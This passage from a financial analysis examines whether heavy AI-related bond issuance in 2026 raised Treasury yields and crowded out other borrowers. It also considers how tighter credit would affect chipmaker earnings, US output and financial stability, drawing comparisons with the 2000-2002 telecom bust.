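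A Treasury yield combines the short-term interest rates investors expect over the bond's life with a term premium, the extra return for tying up money for longer. Additional bond supply should mainly raise the term premium. Between February 27 and May 27, the ten-year yield rose about 0.51 percentage points. Karoui's PIMCO note, *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, attributes 0.38 points of that rise to expected rates and 0.13 to the term premium. Even if AI debt caused the whole increase in the term premium, it would account for only about a quarter of the rise in the yield. The split is a model estimate, and it predates June's record AI borrowing, after which AI debt may have mattered more.

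Several other causes are at least as plausible:

- **Oil and inflation.** The Iran war raised energy prices, and October's inflation report briefly pushed yields up.
- **Fed policy.** Calhoun (2026), in *The hawk Fed Chair who broke the bond market?*, linked September's fall in Treasury prices to Warsh's readiness to raise rates.
- **Deficits.** The US government owes about $40 trillion in total and runs deficits above 6% of GDP. An economist in Ma (2026), *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh is actually managing U.S. debt costs not inflation*, tied even the Fed's decisions to "how precarious the U.S. debt picture is".
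- **Japanese investors.** They have long been dependable buyers of long Treasuries, but can now earn attractive yields at home.

TwentyFour Asset Management considers AI bonds an extra source of pressure on long yields, but less important than deficits, weaker Japanese demand or persistent inflation. Inflation alone can't explain the rise in long yields since June, because much of that rise also occurred in the yields on inflation-protected Treasuries, according to BTRM's *Where Does the Warsh Fed Go from Here* (2026). Stronger growth, tighter Fed policy, deficits and AI debt could all push up those yields.

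AI could also raise yields without any borrowing. If Amazon paid cash for all its data centers, its orders for chips, steel and electrical work would still add to demand, and the Fed might keep rates higher to contain inflation. In a later PIMCO note, Karoui found that AI spending may be contributing to higher inflation-adjusted rates but saw little evidence that AI bonds were crowding out Treasuries. If that is right, selling fewer bonds would do little to lower rates unless hyperscalers also built less.

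### Whether other companies pay wider spreads

According to 董's early October figures, spreads had risen in 2026 by about 0.25 points on hyperscalers' bonds but only 0.04 points in the wider investment-grade market. For a company borrowing $1 billion, 0.04 points adds $400,000 of interest a year, while a one-point rise in Treasury yields would add $10 million. Hyperscalers make up about 4% of the wider market, so their own bonds account for roughly 0.01 of the 0.04 points.

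John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, described the same divide as "a tale of two markets" in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. According to a summary on Advisor Perspectives, PIMCO also found that AI-related companies had issued nearly a quarter of new dollar bonds from nonfinancial companies, but that spreads for other borrowers hadn't widened meaningfully.

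The evidence since early October is less exact but mostly supports the same conclusion. Record corporate bond sales in October suggest that companies outside AI could still borrow. Meanwhile, junk-rated AI borrowing slumped, and the cost of insuring Oracle's and SpaceX's debt kept rising. In the second half of October, PIMCO saw strain outside AI, among weaker companies and in commercial property, but attributed it to generally higher yields.

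Spreads alone can't show whether AI borrowing crowds out other borrowers, because they leave out changes in Treasury yields. If AI debt raised Treasury yields by 0.2 percentage points, a tractor maker would pay 0.2 points more to borrow even if its spread stayed the same.

They also miss companies that avoid the crowded part of the market. Karoui calculates that 30-year bonds made up less than 10% of investment-grade dollar issuance by companies other than hyperscalers through late May, the lowest share in several years. BNY attributes these companies' reluctance to sell long-term bonds to high long-term yields and smaller cash needs. A company that sells a ten-year bond instead of a 30-year one still gets its money, but has to refinance 20 years sooner.

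It is also unclear how much of the hyperscalers' own 0.25 points comes from the volume of their bonds. In September, Slok noted that the cost of insuring their debt had risen while the cost of insuring banks' debt had stayed steady, and concluded that investors were reassessing "hyperscaler credit fundamentals". But banks' hedging, which MSCI also mentions, can raise the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt too. Another PIMCO note, Karoui's *The AI Split Between U.S. Dollar and Euro Investment Grade*, proposes a cleaner test, which is to compare the spreads on a company's dollar and euro bonds. The same company stands behind both, so if only the dollar spread widens, weaker credit is unlikely to be the reason.

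### Whether hyperscalers take money from weaker AI companies

In October, large companies returned to the bond market while junk-rated AI borrowers mostly stayed out. This is weak evidence of crowding out, because many funds that buy Amazon's bonds can't buy a neocloud's junk bonds. The two groups compete more directly for money from banks, insurers and private credit funds, which lend to both.

Investors' limits on exposure to one company link AI borrowing more clearly to other borrowers' costs. A developer that relies on rent from Meta may have to pay more to borrow because of Meta's own borrowing, even if nothing is wrong with the developer's project.

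Investors also had reasons unrelated to hyperscalers' bonds, such as construction delays, to avoid weaker AI companies. CleanSpark still found plenty of buyers at a high enough yield. Weaker companies clearly had to pay more to borrow, but hyperscalers may have caused only a small part of the increase.

### Whether the supply of money can grow

Crowding out would be less of a problem if higher yields drew in new savings. Households and pension funds may put more money into bonds at 5% than at 3%. Foreign investors can also help, but only if they bring additional money to the US. If they sell Treasuries to buy Meta's bonds, the Treasury has to find new buyers.

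Hyperscalers also borrow abroad, which spreads their demand for credit over more markets. Alphabet raised 5.5 billion Australian dollars in 2026, but paid 6.98% on the 20-year portion, its highest borrowing cost ever.

When a company spends borrowed money, the recipients can lend or invest it. If Amazon borrows $1 billion to buy chips, much of that becomes cash for Nvidia and its suppliers. They may not want 30-year bonds, though, so long-term yields could still rise while money for short-term loans remained plentiful.

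Faster growth from AI could eventually raise incomes and tax revenue, allowing people to save more and governments to borrow less. But a growing number of central bankers expect AI to push interest rates up, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. PIMCO, in a note published by Advisor Perspectives (2026), found little historical support for that prediction. Either way, hyperscalers are selling their bonds now, and the extra income may take years to arrive.

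The Treasury can relieve some of the pressure on long-term bonds by buying them back. In August, after the 30-year yield reached 5.31%, its highest since 2007, the department said it would at least double some of its purchases of long-term debt. But if it funds those purchases by selling short-term debt, the government owes as much as before and has to refinance more often.

### What data could separate the explanations

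Each explanation implies a different pattern in bond prices:

| If this is the main cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| AI borrowing | Long yields jump when companies announce unexpectedly large bond sales, and swap rates rise more than Treasury yields |
| Deficits | Treasury yields rise more than swap rates, especially on news of larger deficits |
| Fed policy | Two-year yields rise about as much as 30-year yields, or more |
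| Oil and inflation | Ordinary Treasury yields rise more than inflation-protected ones |
| Growth from AI investment | Inflation-protected yields rise along with growth forecasts, even when AI companies borrow little |

De Vere and colleagues tried a version of the swap test in a February 2026 article, using three estimates of the term premium. On all three, the gap between ten-year and 30-year Treasury yields had become more sensitive to the premium. On two, the gap between 30-year Treasury yields and swap rates had become less sensitive, as they would expect if AI borrowing were adding to the supply of interest-rate risk. On the third, it had become modestly more sensitive. Most of 2026's AI bonds came after the article, so repeating the test with data through November would give a better answer.

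Daily prices could also help, but they can be hard to interpret. Treasury yields fell during part of October's technology sell-off. PIMCO attributed the fall to investors seeking safety, but yields could also have fallen because investors expected AI companies to borrow less. An unexpected large bond sale on a day without other economic news would be a better test.

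## What tighter credit would do to company earnings and the economy

A sudden drop in AI borrowing could hurt other companies even if that borrowing has done little to raise their interest rates. Developers would build fewer data centers, chipmakers would sell less, and share prices would probably fall before either change showed up in company accounts. Ajay Rajadhyaksha, Barclays' global chairman of research, said in November that if AI shares collapsed, the rest of the stock market would follow, households would feel poorer, and American consumers might finally cut back, according to MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds, other pillars holding up the U.S. economy* (2026).

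### How long each step takes

Tighter credit reduces new projects first, because a developer that can't borrow usually gives up before construction starts. Sites already under construction mostly go ahead, because their loans are already signed. In November, Barclays estimated that 70% to 80% of the new US data-center capacity that could open in 2027 was already under construction, according to 金融界's *巴克莱：AI增长故事未终结，2027年标普500盈利仍有望增15%* (2026). The loans that developers failed to get in autumn 2026 would therefore mostly have paid for sites opening in 2028 or later.

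Chip orders can fall sooner because customers install chips near the end of construction and can delay buying them. Barclays expected hyperscalers to do 55% of their 2027 capital spending in the second half of the year, including 29% in the last quarter. If they spent $1 trillion that year, $550 billion of it would come after June. They have already committed some of that money, but they can more easily cancel spending planned for late in the year.

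Customers other than hyperscalers supplied about 44% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the latest quarter. If tighter lending cut their purchases by a third, that revenue would fall by about 15%. Profit would fall by a slightly larger percentage, since Nvidia would still have to pay its engineers. But while chips are scarce, hyperscalers might buy whatever neoclouds couldn't afford, in which case Nvidia would lose very little.

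The delays below are rough estimates, and they assume that lenders stay cautious for a year or more.

| What falls | How long after lenders pull back |
|---|---|
| Share and bond prices of weaker AI companies | days |
| New data-center projects | one to six months |
| Chip orders | six to 18 months |
| Suppliers' profits | one or two quarters after orders, or longer if they have a backlog |
| Household spending and investment outside AI | one to two years |

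Barclays strategist Venu Krishna published a note on December 1, summarized in 金融界's *AI交易急转！巴克莱：2026年至今已融资4620亿美元* (2026). By then, neoclouds had lost 51% of their market value since the end of September, and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, had entered a correction, which usually means a fall of at least 10%. The spread on Oracle's ten-year bonds had risen from just over 2 percentage points to nearly 3.7, while Microsoft's had barely widened.

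Analysts kept raising their revenue forecasts for neoclouds during the sell-off. Krishna concluded that investors were worried about the companies' debts and financing costs but still believed in demand for computing. The gap between Oracle and Microsoft supports that view, since both sell AI computing but Oracle depends far more on lenders. The revenue forecasts are weaker evidence, because analysts often cut them late. Krishna also attributed the fall partly to the US midterm elections and a leadership crisis at Nvidia, so tighter credit can't explain all of it.

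### Whether investors were in denial

Alex Altmann, who heads tactical equity strategy at Barclays, said on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, recorded on October 28, that investors were in a "denial phase" about the trouble at neoclouds. Altmann estimated that AI companies would supply 75% of the S&P 500's earnings growth in 2027, with about two-thirds coming from chips. Rijo (2026), in *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays*, reported the interview and a Barclays survey in which "only 60%" of investors saw AI financing as a problem.

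The 60% figure alone is poor evidence of complacency. A majority would be surprising if the respondents were in denial, and the result depends heavily on how the question was worded and who answered it. An investor who owns Microsoft shares could reasonably say that financing isn't a problem, because Microsoft can pay for its data centers from its own income, and still think that CoreWeave is in trouble.

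Altmann's better argument was that an overwhelming majority of investors would still say they were bullish on AI shares. Bank of America's monthly surveys of fund managers also suggest that many investors knew about the risk in October and held the shares anyway.

| | October survey | November survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2–8 | November 6–12 |
| Fund managers | 161 | 169 |
| Money they manage | $453 billion | $461 billion |
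| Net overweight in technology shares | 37% | 12% |
| Named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk | 23% | 34% |
| Expected a hyperscaler to cut capital spending within six months | 30% | 52% |
| Average cash holding | 3.9% | 3.6% |

A manager is overweight if technology makes up more of the fund than of its benchmark. 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) defines the net figure as the share of managers who are overweight minus the share who are underweight. The drop from 37% to 12% is in that figure, not in technology's share of managers' portfolios. A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do a lot of damage.

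In October, 45% of the managers surveyed expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, 王 reported. The 45% were not all predicting a crash, because a manager who expects a bubble to form in 2027 has a reason to own AI shares until then. Managers in the same survey had their largest net overweight in technology since August 2020.

By November, fund managers' net overweight in tech had fallen by the most in a month since June 2006, and a record 38% of managers thought companies were investing too much, according to *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026). Only 16% wanted companies to spend more, while 42% wanted them to strengthen their balance sheets, according to *Bank of America* (Коммерсантъ, 2026). Managers ranked a credit event at a hyperscaler, such as a default, as the second-biggest tail risk.

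The rise from 23% to 34% partly reflects less worry about bond yields. In September and October, 31% to 33% of managers named a disorderly rise in yields as the biggest risk. In November only 13% did, which left many managers to pick a different risk. The share naming hyperscalers as the most likely source of a credit crisis hardly changed, at 39% in October and 38% in November, although 王 describes the October answer as a cut in capital spending and *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) describes the November one as hyperscalers' bonds.

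Managers still didn't seem to expect a crisis. They had reduced their cash holdings, and only 3% predicted a recession, even though more than half expected a cut in AI spending. Some probably hoped for a cut, because it would leave hyperscalers with more cash. But managers may have been complacent in November about how far the effects of a cut would spread.

### Barclays' forecast and its stress test

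Barclays stayed optimistic after the sell-off. In November it forecast that S&P 500 earnings per share would rise about 15%, from $377 in 2026 to $434 in 2027, and it lowered its end-2027 target for the index only from 8,800 to 8,700, according to 东方财富网's *巴克莱策略师预计标普500指数到2027年底有15%的上涨空间* (2026). Goldman Sachs also had a target of 8,700 for late 2027 but expected earnings growth to slow from 36% in 2026 to 11% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs Sets 8,700 S&P 500 Target as 2027 Earnings Growth Slows* (2026).

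Much of the 15% earnings growth that Barclays forecasts depends on a few industries. Chips, hardware and capital goods make up 32% of the index by value but supply 73% of the expected growth. If AI companies supply 75% of the growth, as Altmann estimates, they account for about $43 of the $57 increase in earnings per share. If their profits stayed level, the index's earnings would grow by less than 4%.

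Barclays also tested what would happen if chipmakers earned 15% less in 2027 than it expected. 金融界 reported that the index's earnings would still grow by 14.6%. That can't be right if the test started from the $434 forecast. Growth of 14.6% means earnings of about $432, so the cut would reduce earnings by only $2 a share. If $2 is 15% of chipmakers' profits, their total contribution is about $13 a share. Yet even on a cautious reading of Altmann's estimate, chips supply at least half of the $57 increase, or about $28, and companies that were already profitable can't add more to the index's earnings than they earn in total.

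The table shows how much growth would remain under different assumptions about chipmakers' share of the index's 2027 profit. The last column uses a second Barclays test, in which profits in other industries also disappoint.

| Chipmakers' share of 2027 profits | Chip profits 15% lower | Chip profits 25% lower | Chip profits 10% lower, all others 2% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.4% | 12.2% | 11.9% |
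| 20% | 11.7% | 9.4% | 11.0% |
| 30% | 9.9% | 6.5% | 10.1% |

In *若芯片盈利下修15%，标普500还能维持两位数上涨*, 李 gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same test, but says only that growth would stay in double digits and above its long-term trend. Growth of 10% to 13% would fit that description. The 14.6% could also be correct if Barclays started from a higher forecast, which would be about 18% if chipmakers earn a fifth of the profits. But MarketWatch gives the average Wall Street forecast as 15% too, so it isn't clear where 18% would come from, and about 12% is a safer reading of the test.

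The size of the cut matters more than this discrepancy. Barclays chose the size by comparing analysts' forecasts each September 30 with what companies earned in the following fiscal year. Over 20 years, forecasts for chipmakers were further off than those for any other sector, 李 reports, and the largest overestimates were 15% to 25%. But that range excludes the 2008 financial crisis and the recovery from it, and the 20-year record starts after the technology bust of 2001. Credit dried up in both downturns, so a test of tighter credit should probably include them.

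The main index of chip shares had fallen 34% from its June peak. Rajadhyaksha said leading chip companies traded at only three to four times their expected earnings, which looked more like mid-cycle fear than a bubble about to burst. But prices that low also suggest that investors don't believe the earnings forecasts, because they would pay more than four years' worth of profits for the shares if they expected those profits to hold up.

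### How much of US output is at stake

Estimates of what AI adds to the US economy vary widely. Rajadhyaksha said it had added more than one percentage point to growth in 2026, and The Next Web reported that investment in information technology contributed 1.4 points in the first quarter. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that data-center construction had so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom.

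Imports account for much of the difference between the estimates. When a company buys $4 billion of imported servers and puts them in a $1 billion building, US investment rises by $5 billion, but only the building adds to US output. The larger estimates appear to count the investment without subtracting the imports. Furman's estimate is the better guide to what Americans would lose if the AI buildout stopped. Some of the rest of the loss would fall on countries that make the servers, such as Taiwan.

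If the whole 0.6% disappeared within a year, US growth would be about 1.8% instead of the 2.4% that Barclays forecasts, a noticeable slowdown but well short of a recession. Most fund managers seem to expect something similar.

A severe fall in share prices could do more damage than reversing the boom's gains. By a common rule of thumb, households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for every dollar their shares lose. If American households lost $5 trillion, they would gradually cut their spending by about $150 billion a year, or roughly 0.5% of US output. Companies outside AI might then postpone their own investments. The Federal Reserve could cut its rate, and AI companies would compete less for long-term money, so lower interest rates would offset some of the damage.

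Tighter credit could even help if it came early enough to stop companies from building data centers that would later stand empty. Rajadhyaksha thinks some construction delays may benefit technology companies by reducing the risk that they build too much.

### Why central banks are worried

The Bank of England is more concerned about the links between lenders than about the direct loss of output. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of November 26 described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said the growing connections made stress in one area more likely to spread to another. The market could probably cope with the volume of bonds that hyperscalers are on track to sell in 2026, which is only about 8% of what investment-grade companies issue, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

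The bank worries that several problems could occur at once. Government bond yields are near 20-year highs in several countries, many households have less money to spare, and governments with large debts can do less to support the economy in a downturn. Hedge funds have also borrowed heavily to buy government bonds. A fund that lost money on AI shares might have to sell those bonds quickly, which would push yields up just as share prices were falling.

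The Bank of England found that spillovers between markets had been limited through the autumn, even though investors repeatedly revised their expectations for AI companies' earnings. The October and November sell-offs were a fair test of how markets handle a sharp fall in prices, but they did not test how markets would handle a default by a large borrower.

The Bank for International Settlements has warned that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis did, according to The Next Web. Before 2008, banks backed their own off-balance-sheet vehicles, much as hyperscalers now back data-center projects. The comparison is weaker on size, because Americans owed more than $10 trillion on their homes in 2008, whereas companies raised about $680 billion of AI debt worldwide from January 2025 to September 2026. Many lenders before 2008 also funded long-term assets with overnight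 loans, while the insurers and bond funds that hold much of the AI debt mostly don't have to repay their own investors overnight.

In July, Fitch expected the economy to absorb a modest pullback in AI but thought a larger, longer one could have wider effects on markets and credit.

### The telecom bust of 2000 to 2002

The closest precedent for a bust in borrowed technology spending is probably the telecom bust. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable and buy mobile licenses, expecting internet traffic to soar. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2002 that telecom companies worldwide had borrowed more than $1 trillion from 1998 through 2001, or about $250 billion a year. The world economy is now more than three times as large in dollars, so the equivalent today would be at least $750 billion a year. Companies borrowed for AI at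 a rate of about $620 billion a year in the first nine months of 2026, which is comparable in scale, but the AI boom has not yet lasted as long.

Internet traffic roughly doubled every year after 2000, but telecom companies had built for much faster growth, and better equipment let each fiber carry far more data. Most of the new long-distance cable in the United States sat unused for years, and prices collapsed. AI companies start from a stronger position, since customers are renting nearly all the computing they can get. That may not protect lenders, because capacity can still grow faster than demand, as it did in telecom.

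Suppliers suffered badly. Lucent, which made telecom equipment and lent customers money to buy it, lost more than half its revenue between 2000 and 2002, far worse than the 15% cut in Barclays' test. Nvidia has much more cash than Lucent had and lends less directly, but its investments and guarantees still expose it to its own customers.

Shareholders and bondholders took most of the losses in the telecom bust. WorldCom, the largest failure, was rated investment grade until about two months before it went bankrupt in July 2002, and its bondholders recovered a little over a third of their money. Its accounts were fraudulent, which makes it a poor model for Oracle or CoreWeave. No major US bank failed because of telecom loans. Greenspan attributed this partly to derivatives that had spread the losses among insurers, pension funds and others. The US recession of 2001 was short and mild.

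A similar outcome is plausible for AI, because the hyperscalers can repay their bonds with income from other businesses, and banks could absorb the discounts seen so far on their largest AI loans. But Greenspan's explanation looked less reassuring after 2008, when spreading losses widely left investors unsure which institutions were about to fail. Spreading losses works best when investors know what they own, which is why the Bank of England objects to opaque financing.

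Lenders to AI companies also have worse collateral than telecom lenders had in 2000. Fiber laid that year could still carry traffic 20 years later, so anyone who bought it cheaply could wait for demand to grow. A lender that takes over a neocloud's chips has only a few years to find someone who will pay to use them.
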